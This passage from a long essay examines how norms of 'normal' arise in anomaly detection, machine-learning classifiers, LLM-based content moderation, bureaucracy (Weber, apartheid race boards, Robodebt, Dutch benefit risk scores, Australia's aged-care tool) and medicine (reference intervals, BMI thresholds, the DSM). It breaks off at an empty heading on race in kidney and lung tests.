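The definition of normal can depend on context. A mean daily temperature below freezing is an anomaly in the Amazon rainforest but ordinary in the Antarctic. Credit-card companies use similar methods to look for purchases that are unusual for a particular customer, which is why a traveller's card may stop working abroad.

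Low density means only that a case is rare. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned what cats look like. A dog is a true anomaly because it isn't a cat. A LaPerm is a cat of a rare breed, and a newly bred variety is a cat that the model has not yet been updated to include. Essentially the same methods detect all three, without distinguishing between them. Low density also doesn't show that something is wrong. Another of Ruff and colleagues' examples is a patient who survives a disease for an unusually long time, which would delight doctors. Galton would have found such a case interesting too, but his scale had a good end and a bad end. Density doesn't measure whether a case is good or bad, so a bank that treats its most unusual customers as suspects has added that judgement itself.

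When the data describe people, members of small groups are at particular risk of being flagged as abnormal. *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a set of face images in which African Americans make up less than 15 per cent of the pictures but many of the outliers. The paper suggests that the model has limited capacity to encode faces and uses it for the most common features, so it reproduces rarer faces badly and flags them. *Outlier Detection Bias Busted* (2024) tested the idea more directly by introducing known flaws into data, such as making one group smaller or measuring it less precisely. All the detection algorithms in the study then treated groups unfairly, though the flaws that affected them most varied between algorithms.

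*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that density depends on how someone has chosen to represent the data, so it isn't an objective measure of what is common. Suppose a bank's card payments run from £1 to £100, and their density at each amount *x* is proportional to 1/*x*. The density near £100 is then a hundredth of the density near £1, so the program will rank payments near £100 as the most unusual. If the bank instead records the logarithm of each payment, as analysts often do with money, the density is the same everywhere and no payment is more unusual than any other, even though the payments haven't changed.

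Le Lan and Dinh prove that this is a general problem. For any continuous distribution that meets some weak conditions, there is a reversible change of representation that makes the density uniform, and other changes can give each case any density one chooses. More data or a better model would not help, because the proof assumes that the model already matches the distribution perfectly. Canguilhem said that a doctor cannot determine what is healthy from an average, and Le Lan and Dinh's proof adds that density by itself is not enough to determine even what is unusual. They advise stating openly what prior knowledge one is using to call something an anomaly.

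### When the system supplies its own data

Most organisations retrain their systems as new data come in, which can correct an outdated norm. When customers first began paying by phone, such payments would have looked anomalous, but a model retrained a year later would have classified them as routine. Ruff and colleagues describe this as updating a model to the "new normal".

Problems arise when the new data depend on the old model's decisions. Suppose the bank uses the lower threshold, investigates only the 5,850 customers flagged, and confirms 900 frauds. The 100 fraudsters it missed stay in the records as honest, and next year's model learns from those records. If the 100 had something in common, such as many small payments through a particular shop, the records provide further evidence that this pattern is normal. The bank will also find more fraud wherever it has looked hardest. Pasquinelli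 similarly argues that police software that maps past crime reinforces existing patterns of race and class.

Hashimoto and colleagues studied another route, in which people leave a service that works badly for them. In one simulation, two groups begin with 1,000 users each, and the classifier serves both equally well. Users leave in proportion to the errors they suffer, and the programmers retrain the model on data from the users who remain. In some round, one group happens to supply slightly less data. The next model fits that group a little worse, so more of its members leave. After 500 rounds almost no data come from that group, although nobody set out to favour the other one.

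The bank's loop, unlike Hacking's looping effect, works even if customers never notice it. A customer could live as before and still become more normal or less normal each year, because the records that define normality have changed.

### A norm calculated from below

In *Arcana Mathematica Imperii*, Pasquinelli traces the computational norm from the New York subway, where a transit policeman named Jack Maple began marking crimes in crayon on 55 feet of maps in the late 1980s, to software that looks for patterns in any kind of data. He argues that pattern and anomaly depend on each other, because a program can find an anomaly only against some regularity, and a regularity appears only when the program evens out the differences between cases. This closely describes anomaly detection, as does his account of its results, in which a new norm shows up as a dense region of the data and deviations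 lie around the edge.

One harmless example he gives is from basketball. The sport traditionally has five positions, but an analysis by the company Ayasdi sorted players into 13, which no coach or league had defined. Someone had still chosen which statistics to collect about each player, and Le Lan and Dinh's result implies that measuring the players differently could have produced different groups.

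The political geographer Louise Amoore goes further than Pasquinelli, arguing that deep neural networks generate norms as well as apply them. Amoore points out that older software followed rules written by experts, such as rating an applicant high-risk if their income and savings were both below set figures. An applicant could read the rule and object to it. A deep neural network, which passes data through many layers of adjustable numbers, derives its own features from examples. In Amoore's view, it therefore produces new thresholds for what counts as normal or risky, and these shift as the data change. Removing an objectionable input may not help, since the network can give weight to other inputs that serve as proxies for it.

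The Pinterest example supports that last point. Amoore's broader claim holds for part of the process. A network might link fraud to a combination of 40 features that no banker would have thought of, and customers who fit it would come under suspicion though nobody had intended it. Yet the bank's investigators decided what counted as fraud when they supplied the labels, and its managers decided how much suspicion was enough. Amoore's own account of how designers work supports this, because they begin with a target output and adjust the network until it produces that output. Whoever sets the target sets something very like an institutional norm.

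Claim B, that the norm now comes from a calculation instead of an institution, is therefore about half right for a classifier. The learning algorithm works out which features go with the label, and people set nearly everything else. The claim is closer to the truth for anomaly detection, where there are no labels and the algorithm derives what counts as normal from the data, although people still choose the measurements and the cut-off. Pasquinelli concedes part of this when he writes that earlier norms, preserved in documents and records, always influence the computation of new ones.

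### Can such a system recognise something new?

Pasquinelli and Joler also argue that machine learning has a built-in limit they call "the undetection of the new". They say a classifier cannot recognise something unique the first time it appears. Their examples are a new metaphor in poetry, a new joke in conversation, and an unusual object on the road, which might be a pedestrian or a plastic bag. This last kind of failure, they note, has already caused deaths involving self-driving cars. They say machine learning also "automates the dictatorship of the past", because programs that predict or generate repeat old patterns.

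For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, the first claim is nearly true by definition. A program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs will put a rabbit in one group or the other, perhaps with a low score. Anomaly detection is meant to catch such cases. A detector can flag the rabbit without identifying it, and in a car, a flag like that may be enough to trigger braking. Pasquinelli had earlier described learning without labels as a way to uncover "unknown unknowns", which fits poorly with his later essay.

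Detectors do miss things, however. Le Lan and Dinh cite several studies in which models trained on small photographs from one standard collection failed to mark pictures from a completely different collection as unusual. Those results date from before 2021, but the mathematical reason Le Lan and Dinh give for such failures does not depend on the model's size or age. It would be fair to call this "unreliable detection", but "undetection" is too strong.

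Language models weaken the claim much more. The 2020 essay assumes that a system can use a category only after seeing labelled examples of it, but a large language model can apply a category its user has just invented, working from a description in ordinary words. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the music company Spotify, reports that language models have improved the detection of sarcasm and coded language, but that they often misread implicit cues that human readers easily understand. A language model may therefore still misread a new joke, but the joke's newness no longer guarantees that it will.

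The essay's view of creativity has held up least well. Pasquinelli and Joler thought that machine learning could only improvise within the styles of its training data. By 2026, AI systems had proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before. Their training data could not have contained those proofs, so a system that learns from past data can evidently produce something new.

The phrase "dictatorship of the past" still applies, but more narrowly. It describes the bank's retraining loop well, and the records in which missed fraudsters count as honest. It also describes a problem that Palla and colleagues found in content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a platform removes. When a company changes its rules, it seldom has the means to relabel all its old examples, so a classifier trained on them keeps enforcing parts of a policy the company has dropped. In these cases, the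 past has this influence because an organisation has kept its old labels or learns only from its own decisions. It could change either, though doing so would take resources.

### Writing the category as a prompt

To turn a moderation rule into a classifier, policy staff once wrote guidelines, people labelled thousands of posts by them, and engineers trained a model on the labels. With a language model, staff can put the policy and the post they want to check into the prompt, the text that tells the model what to do. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe this as turning a machine-learning task into "a policy writing task". They built a small model and trained it to interpret whatever policy it receives instead of memorising one. Across seven kinds of harmful content, it was at least as accurate as leading models a hundred times its size, and it runs on a single consumer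 graphics card.

*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that compares each post with an editable library of past cases. A change of policy moved 10,000 of the study's 50,000 posts from acceptable to unacceptable, from unacceptable to acceptable, or to a different level of risk. Moderators could apply the new policy by editing the library, without retraining the model. A norm changed this way looks much more like an administrative instruction than something calculated from what people post.

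*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a system that receives an instruction, a policy and a post, and returns the probability that the post breaks the policy. As with the older method, somebody has to set a threshold for that probability.

When a system learns from thousands of labelled examples, one annotator's odd decision hardly matters because the others outweigh it. A prompt offers no such protection against small changes. Palla and colleagues point to research in which switching from paragraphs to bullet points, or changing capital letters and spacing, noticeably altered a model's answers. A platform could therefore move the line between acceptable and unacceptable posts by reformatting its prompt, without intending to or noticing. If it keeps no record of changes to its prompts, nobody can later work out why a particular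 post was removed.

The meaning of the words in a prompt also has to come from somewhere. In 2025 the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, reviewed grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds research, libraries and museums. Court documents published by ACLS (2026), an association of scholarly societies that sued over the cuts, include the prompt that DOGE official Justin Fox gave ChatGPT for 1,162 grant descriptions. Fox began with "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and asked for a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters.

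The prompt didn't define "DEI", so ChatGPT had to rely on its training for the meaning. The words "at all" set a very low threshold without using a number. The government later argued in court that any classification by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Slammed by Judge for AI Use in Cutting $100 Million* (2026). In the decision, as quoted by SDNY Blog, she found that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and she called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

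The judge was right about who was responsible, but the norm had two sources. Officials decided that a connection with DEI would count against a grant, and a language model supplied much of the working definition of DEI from patterns in text that other people had written. Because DOGE prompted the model instead of training an ordinary classifier, nobody there had to read a few hundred grants first and decide, one at a time, which of them the term covered.

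## What happens when office categories become automated decisions?

DOGE's staff sorted grants without a written definition of the category they were applying. In a government office, someone is supposed to write the rule before officials apply it to individual cases. Pasquinelli and Joler name bureaucracy among the institutions whose power AI extends, and applying rules to cases is the kind of work that software would take over.

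### Rules, files and registers

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard account of such an office early in the twentieth century. In *Bureaucracy*, he describes officials who have fixed responsibilities, train for the job and do it full time. They answer to superiors, to whom a citizen can appeal. They work from written documents, "the files", and follow general rules that a newcomer can learn. An authority with power over some matter should issue a rule that covers everyone, the purest form of institutional norm, rather than a separate command for each person.

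Weber contrasted the office with rule by personal favour, in which a lord could grant one tenant a privilege and refuse it to the next. An official who decides "without regard for persons" must treat two applicants with the same papers alike, whichever he prefers. Weber also saw a drawback, because he wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more completely it removes love, hatred and everything else that escapes calculation. He described a caricature of the modern judge as an automaton that takes in documents and fees at the top and delivers the verdict, with its reasons, at the bottom. Lawyers angrily rejected the picture, and Weber suggested that this was perhaps because a fully bureaucratic court would come close to it.

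Two more of Weber's points matter for the argument about AI. The first is that every official act has, at least in principle, reasons behind it that people can debate rationally. The second is that large companies have the same structure as ministries. Weber thought a bureaucracy had the same character whether its authority was "private" or "public", which is another reason to doubt that the state alone ever controlled norms.

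An office can apply its rules only if it has the facts in a usable form. In *Seeing Like a State*, the American political scientist James Scott uses the term "legibility" to describe how a central administration makes people and places readable by simplifying and recording them. He calls the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about its subjects' wealth, land or even identity. If a village has a dozen men called Juan and no surnames, a tax collector cannot tell which of them has paid. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take permanent surnames from a printed catalogue. Officials distributed the names by district, and in some towns nearly every surname began with the same letter.

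In many villages, one family grew grain on a field, others grazed animals there after the harvest, and others gathered wood at its edge. Land registers simplified this by recording only one taxpaying owner per plot. Once courts and tax officers relied on the register, the recorded owner could shut the others out, and the way villagers used the land came to match the record.

Surnames and plot numbers, like the Prussian tables, don't rank people. But a form with one box for the owner has no place to record a neighbour's grazing rights, and what happens to people like that neighbour depends on how much the office relies on its records to make decisions.

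### Race classification under apartheid

*Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems, describes how two South African laws of 1950 assigned every person to a racial group, which determined where they could live and work. The four basic groups were Europeans, Asiatics, "coloured" people of mixed descent, and "natives", whom officials also called Bantu. The first classifications came from the boxes ticked on census returns in 1951.

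The laws assumed that each person had exactly one race and that an official could discover it. Nobody had a scientific definition. The boards that heard disputed cases went by appearance and by "general acceptance", which meant asking employers, clergy and neighbours how they regarded the person. Officials studied people's profiles, felt their earlobes and pushed a pencil into their hair to see whether it stayed. Police asked one man which football club he belonged to and, when he named a coloured team, told him that only natives played football.

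About 100,000 people applied for reclassification, and few succeeded. Appeals took fourteen months on average. A child waiting to be reclassified as white could not attend a white school, and attending a coloured one might count as evidence against her, so some children studied by post. A girl in Cape Town did this for eight years before her family won. The jazz musician Vic Wilkinson, who had married across racial lines and moved between neighbourhoods, received his fifth racial classification at fifty. Bowker and Star use "torque" to describe how a classification twists a life that does not fit it.

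Officials could also trust the record over the person carrying it. A man from Natal who could not read went to jail because pages were missing from the passbook that black South Africans had to carry. The printers had left out pages 33 to 48 and bound in pages 49 to 64 twice. He had to appeal to the Supreme Court to overturn the conviction, and until then his prison record kept him out of work.

Apartheid fits only part of Foucault's account. The state compared people, ranked them and excluded most of them, but it did not press them to become more like the group at the top. It paid attention to informers and prosecuted people for crossing the lines between groups. The categories were rigid, but officials had wide discretion in applying them, and an interview in one registration queue took about twelve minutes. The discretion these boards had counts against the hope that human judgement will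 soften a harsh classification.

### Robodebt

In Australia, a benefits agency removed most of the human judgement from one calculation and sent demands for money to hundreds of thousands of people. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' totals for longer periods, often a whole year. From early 2015 until late 2019, the agency compared these totals with the earnings people had reported. Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* acknowledges that the agency calculated some debts from averaged income when a difference was unexplained.

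According to the commission's account, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the agency told the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, the program divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period under review.

Suppose Mia earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer's record gives the whole financial year as her period of employment, so the program calculates

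A$26,000 / 26 fortnights = A$1,000 a fortnight

To keep the sums short, suppose that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. (The real rules had more steps.)

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What the program assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$500 |
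| Benefit due on the assumed income | – | A$75 |
| Apparent overpayment | – | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to A$5,525, but Mia owes nothing. Real cases were similar. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a former student who had worked full time for six months and then stopped to study. The agency averaged the student's wages over the whole year. According to national statistics office figures cited in the same article, around 53 per cent of casual workers in 2014 had pay that varied between pay periods.

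Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. The scheme therefore measured everyone against an employee with a steady job all year, although no official had to regard that employee as an ideal. It treated Mia's average for the year as her actual income in each fortnight. Quetelet had made a related mistake when he took the average of soldiers' chest measurements for a true value behind them.

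The Royal Commission called the Robodebt program "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, and it changed only when a person changed those rules. It used no machine learning, so it did not learn from past cases, and it did not estimate anyone's risk. Robodebt therefore does not support claim B, that the norm now comes from data. It does not support claim C either, because a public agency designed and ran the scheme.

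Officials had used averaging even before automation, though "relatively seldom" and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to the commission's report as quoted by LSJ, an Australian law journal. Automation changed the scale. Information Age's *Crude and cruel* reports that the aim was to make as many "compliance interventions" in a week as the department usually made in a year. By Christmas 2016, the agency was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*.

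Robodebt also shifted the burden of proof to the people accused of owing money. To recover an old payment lawfully, the agency had to be satisfied that the person had been overpaid in that particular fortnight, which a yearly figure cannot establish. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Those who could not find them were in a similar position to applicants to the South African boards.

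The agency stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, and in 2020 the government decided to cancel every debt that relied on averaging. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some recipients had gone without food and some had taken their own lives, and it puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. An earlier settlement had paid about A$112 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

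The commission found that removing human involvement was a key factor in the harm. Officials also kept the scheme going. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that two people had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of whom had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

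### Risk scores in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning system, called the "risk classification model", to score applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how it worked. One of the features was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. An official then reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand, without seeing the reasons for their scores.

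For years, the authorities demanded that families repay their entire benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. A student with three children under six received a bill for more than €100,000 and spent nine years dealing with the affair, according to a Politico article republished by the AI Incident Database. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Most had low incomes, and a disproportionate number were from ethnic minorities. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

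This case supports claim A better than Robodebt does. The model compared applicants with one another, ranked them, and singled out some for treatment that the rest escaped. It treated being Dutch as normal and anything else as a departure from it. As in the bank example, the model calculated the weights, but people had decided to record citizenship as a sign of risk. People had also decided that a family should lose everything over an incorrect form. Under that policy, a clerk choosing files at random would also have ruined families, but different ones.

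In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped a second Dutch system, SyRI (short for "system risk indication"), which officials at the social affairs ministry had devised in 2014. Four local authorities used it to draw up lists of people suspected of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). The system combined records that different public bodies held about the same person. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so neither the judges nor the people on the lists could check how it worked.

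The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* explains that the judges weighed the aim of fighting fraud against the intrusion into private life and found that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention. Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty, said in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020) that it was one of the first times a court anywhere had stopped welfare authorities from using such technology. The government had aimed SyRI at poor neighbourhoods and, like the bank, would find the most fraud in the places it searched most.

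The ruling settled less than campaigners hoped. In its fourth annual report after the ruling, the Dutch data protection authority complained that "very little has changed" since the benefits scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). NL Times (2026) reported that in May 2026 a commission was still urging a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

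### An assessment that assessors cannot change

Since November 2025, Australia has also used a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool to determine how much publicly funded care older people receive at home. An assessor visits, asks questions and enters the answers. An algorithm, which the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes as rules-based, then assigns the person a funding level. Assessors used to be able to override the result, but a Senate inquiry heard that they lost that power on 1 November 2025. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that one senator asked what purpose the assessors then served.

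Formally, a person still decides. According to an internal email in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), an official called an assessment delegate makes each classification decision but must use the methods the rules prescribe. The delegate signs what the tool produces. Weber's caricature of a judge as an automaton describes this role fairly accurately.

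The tool combines 11 measures that researchers have validated separately, and Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that their errors compound. If each measure were right for 95 per cent of people, and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57 per cent (0.95¹¹). The other 43 per cent would not all get the wrong funding level, because many small errors would cancel each other out or leave the level unchanged. Even so, validating each measure separately is no substitute for testing the tool as a whole.

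Requests for review have risen nearly sixfold, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. This is weaker evidence of error than it looks, since assessors who disagree with a result can no longer change it themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's finding is stronger evidence. In October 2026 the Ombudsman concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and criticised assessors' inability to change results they judged clinically inappropriate, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, but a Senate committee has called for a law to restore assessors' power to override results, reports Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*.

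### Would officials decide better?

Governments adopt these tools partly because human officials are inconsistent. Two assessors may visit the same woman and disagree about how much help she needs, and the one who likes her may be more generous. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, though critical of the Australian programs, grants that each promised more consistency and fairness than fallible human judgement. Weber would have understood the appeal, because a fixed rule protects people who have no connections in the office.

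Unlike an official's mind, a written rule can also be inspected. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher at the Australian National University, identified the fault in Robodebt as early as 2017, because it lay in arithmetic that anyone could repeat. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he remembers thinking, "They can't possibly have done that." The agency kept doing it for two more years, so auditing a rule achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on the findings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that the government consider a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. SyRI would not have met the first recommendation, because its indicators were secret.

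The best-known comparison of human and algorithmic decisions comes from American bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues used records of more than 750,000 defendants in New York City. They trained a program to use a defendant's age, charge and criminal record to predict whether the defendant would fail to appear in court.

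Nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have turned up in court, so the researchers used the differences between judges. Cases were assigned more or less at random, which meant that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the program choose the riskiest of them to jail until it matched a strict judge's jailing rate, and compared the results. They could do this because all of these defendants had been released and their behaviour was on record.

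The program did better than the judges. In a simulation of the whole city, it could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing failures to appear. Either gain was possible while also reducing racial disparities in jailing. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released then failed to appear. Judges had information that the program lacked, such as a defendant's manner in court, but this seems mostly to have made their predictions worse.

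That is strong evidence that trained and experienced officials can predict badly, and that a program can predict better from fewer facts. It is weaker evidence of what happens when a court adopts such a program. Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases there rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their old habits.

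The New York result also doesn't carry over to most of the decisions described above. A bail judge's prediction can be checked against a later outcome, because the defendant either appears or doesn't, but no later event shows how much home care an 85-year-old should receive. Someone has to decide that, just as someone has to decide where to set a threshold, before anyone can sensibly ask whether a program or a person gets it right more often. Robodebt made no predictions, so a more accurate algorithm would not have prevented its errors, but an official who asked Mia for her payslips would have.

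### Language models in the office

The systems described so far apply categories to facts that somebody has already sorted into fixed fields. Much of an official's work is reading letters, interview notes and medical reports, and large language models can now do some of that reading.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) compare large models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies, which also process more information than any one person could. They object to treating the models as intelligent agents in the making. A price sums up countless facts about supply and demand, and an administrative category sums up a population. These summaries are "lossy", meaning that they leave things out and nobody can reconstruct the original from them, but people can still use them to coordinate. Farrell and colleagues argue that a large model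 does something similar with the text that people have written.

On this view, AI and bureaucracy are both machinery for simplifying, so AI does not simply take over bureaucracy's power from outside. The comparison also explains why the results can be both useful and oppressive, as they were with land registers. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, repeat the argument and call the talk of self-motivated agents a category error. That second claim is less convincing now that companies routinely give models long tasks to carry out with little supervision. But the comparison with bureaucracy still holds, because an organisation can use a model as an agent and as office machinery at the same time, as it does its clerks.

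The comparison between office categories and language models is weaker when it comes to reasons. A land register follows a rule for who counts as an owner, and a villager can dispute that rule. A language model has no such written rule to consult. It can produce a reason on request, but that reason is more text from the same process and may not be what determined the answer. This makes Weber's "rationally debatable" reasons harder to find than they were even with Robodebt, where the rule was wrong but clear.

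The British Home Office has tried such a model on asylum cases, using it to summarise the transcript of an applicant's interview for the caseworker who will decide the claim. In an evaluation published in 2025, the department found that the tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case. It also found that 9 per cent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and it removed those from the trial. Although the caseworker still makes the decision, the model writes part of the file, and an official who works from files knows the applicant largely through them.

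If the summary leaves out a detail because few applicants mention anything like it, the caseworker has applied a norm of relevance that no one at the Home Office wrote down. The caseworker can use the references to check what is in the summary, but would have to read the whole transcript to find out what is missing, and that takes the 23 minutes.

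## How does medicine define the normal body and mind, and what does AI inherit from it?

Pasquinelli and Joler think AI extends the power of institutions such as medicine and bureaucracy. But researchers can check a doctor's standard against whether patients recover, get worse or die, a check that benefits offices often lack. Such comparisons have supported some medical norms and undermined others, while some norms have never been tested this way.

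### The middle 95 per cent

A blood test report usually prints each result next to a range and marks anything outside it as high or low. *The Role and Limitations of the Reference Interval Within Clinical Chemistry* (Timbrell, 2024) explains where the range comes from. A laboratory recruits at least 120 people who seem free of disease, measures them and ranks the results. It discards the lowest 2.5 per cent and the highest 2.5 per cent, and the remaining results set the range. With 120 people, this removes three results at each end and leaves 114.

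Before the 1960s, each laboratory set its own "normal range" from a loosely defined group of patients. In 1969 the researchers Gräsbeck and Saris proposed using properly selected healthy people and calling the result a "reference interval". The old name could confuse patients, who might take "normal" to mean healthy, common, harmless or desirable.

The method guarantees that 5 per cent of healthy people fall outside the range on any one test. If a healthy person has *n* independent tests, the chance of at least one "abnormal" result is

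1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 tests, a healthy person's chance of at least one abnormal result works out at 64 per cent. A full blood count often includes 16 measurements, which gives 56 per cent, according to the Bennett Institute's *OpenPathology* (2019). The true figures are probably lower, since measurements from one body tend to rise and fall together. Even so, the Bennett Institute advises against full blood counts as part of routine screening. It quotes a 2017 review in which up to 11 per cent of results were abnormal but fewer than 1 per cent called for any change in a patient's care.

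No theory of disease dictates that the normal range should cover 95 per cent of healthy people. Timbrell cites researchers who would prefer 99.9 per cent, which would cut a healthy person's chance of at least one false alarm in ten tests from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. But a wider range would also classify more sick people as normal, and 120 volunteers are far too few to estimate such extreme limits.

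It is also hard to say who counts as healthy. The University of York's *Normal range or reference interval* notes that almost everyone in Britain has hard fatty deposits in their coronary arteries, which kill many of them, while very few rural Africans do. A range based on British arteries would treat a common cause of death as normal, which is the mistake Canguilhem warned against. Choosing the wrong volunteers can also hide disease in a minority. Black people tend to have more vitamin B12 in their blood than other groups, but laboratories have taken their reference ranges mostly from white volunteers, so Timbrell thinks doctors have probably missed B12 deficiency in Black patients.

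For most common tests, results vary much less from month to month in one healthy person than they do between people. A patient's haemoglobin can therefore fall far below its usual level and still be within the population's normal range. Comparing a new result with the patient's earlier ones would often reveal more, much as a card company looks for purchases that are unusual for one customer. The Bennett Institute suggests that laboratories have kept the population range partly because the alternative is hard to explain.

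Like Quetelet's average, the reference interval is a norm that people calculate from data without machine learning. Companies have long supplied such norms. Few laboratories can recruit 120 healthy people for every test, age group and sex, so many adopt their equipment manufacturer's range.

### Thresholds based on harm

Doctors also use clinical decision limits, which Ozarda's *Distinguishing reference intervals and clinical decision limits* separates from reference intervals. These limits, which may have nothing to do with which results are common, mark the point at which a patient faces a significantly higher risk of harm, or at which a result is enough to diagnose a particular disease.

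Cholesterol shows how much typical and healthy levels can differ. An American survey of 1988–94, reproduced in PCNA's *Lipid Reference Values* (2020), found a median of 200 milligrams per decilitre among men aged 20 and over, with the middle 90 per cent between 139 and 273. American guidance for public screening used 200 as a dividing line, and a man below it with enough protective HDL cholesterol could wait five years for another test. About half of American men were therefore above the line, which doctors could defend because higher cholesterol is associated with more heart disease.

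A patient can also be normal by one kind of limit but not by the other. Doctors use HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, to diagnose diabetes. Timbrell gives its reference interval as 20 to 42 millimoles per mole, but the risk of diabetes is already raised from 40. A patient with a reading of 41 is therefore within the reference interval but has a raised risk of diabetes.

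Risk usually rises gradually, so somebody still has to decide how much of it justifies treatment. In 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the threshold for being overweight to a body mass index of 25, from 27.8 for men and 27.3 for women. Body mass index is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The change reclassified tens of millions of Americans as overweight. A World Health Organization panel later suggested that doctors in Asian countries start to act at 23, because diabetes and heart disease appear at lower weights there.

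The average body mass index in the United States is now about 30. If doctors had used the middle 95 per cent of the population as their standard, the typical American would count as healthy, and the standard would have drifted upwards as people grew heavier. Basing the standard on health outcomes protects against that drift, but the evidence can be hard to interpret. In some data, people with an index of 30 have had a lower death rate than people with an index of 20, which is well inside the recommended range. But serious illness often makes people thin, so this doesn't show that the thinner group would benefit from gaining weight.

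### Removing a diagnosis

Psychiatrists have few blood tests, and their manual relies heavily on the word "normal". *To Normalize is to Impose a Requirement on an Existence* counts 366 uses of "normal" and related words in the fifth edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, about one every 2.7 pages. They include "normal sexual desire" and "normal fluency of speech".

The first edition of the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), published in 1952, listed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Much of the evidence came from men whom psychiatrists had met as patients or in prison, who were not representative of gay men in general. In 1957 the American psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of 30 gay men and 30 straight men, none of them in treatment. She gave them standard personality tests and asked experts to identify the gay men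 from the results. The experts did no better than chance.

Gay activists began disrupting the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in 1970. In December 1973 its trustees voted to remove the diagnosis of homosexuality, and the following year 58 per cent of the members who voted upheld the decision. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a disorder must regularly cause distress or impair a person's social functioning, and that homosexuality did neither. The association kept a narrower diagnosis for people unhappy about their orientation, which survived in some form until 1987.

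Critics complained that a ballot cannot settle a scientific question. A vote could not have settled whether Hooker's results were correct, but Spitzer's criterion was a judgement about what medicine is for, which no experiment could have established. The philosopher Kukla has since proposed a definition that rests on a judgement of this kind. According to *Phenomenology's place in the philosophy of medicine*, Kukla counts something as a health condition if it would be best for "our collective well-being" for health professionals to play a substantial role in dealing with it. Short sight meets that definition however common it becomes, while homosexuality does not and would not have met it in 1952 either.

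The gay activists had a named diagnosis to contest, a published manual that listed it and an association whose meetings they could interrupt. This was a looping effect in which the people classified disputed their classification and got it changed.

### Race in kidney and lung tests

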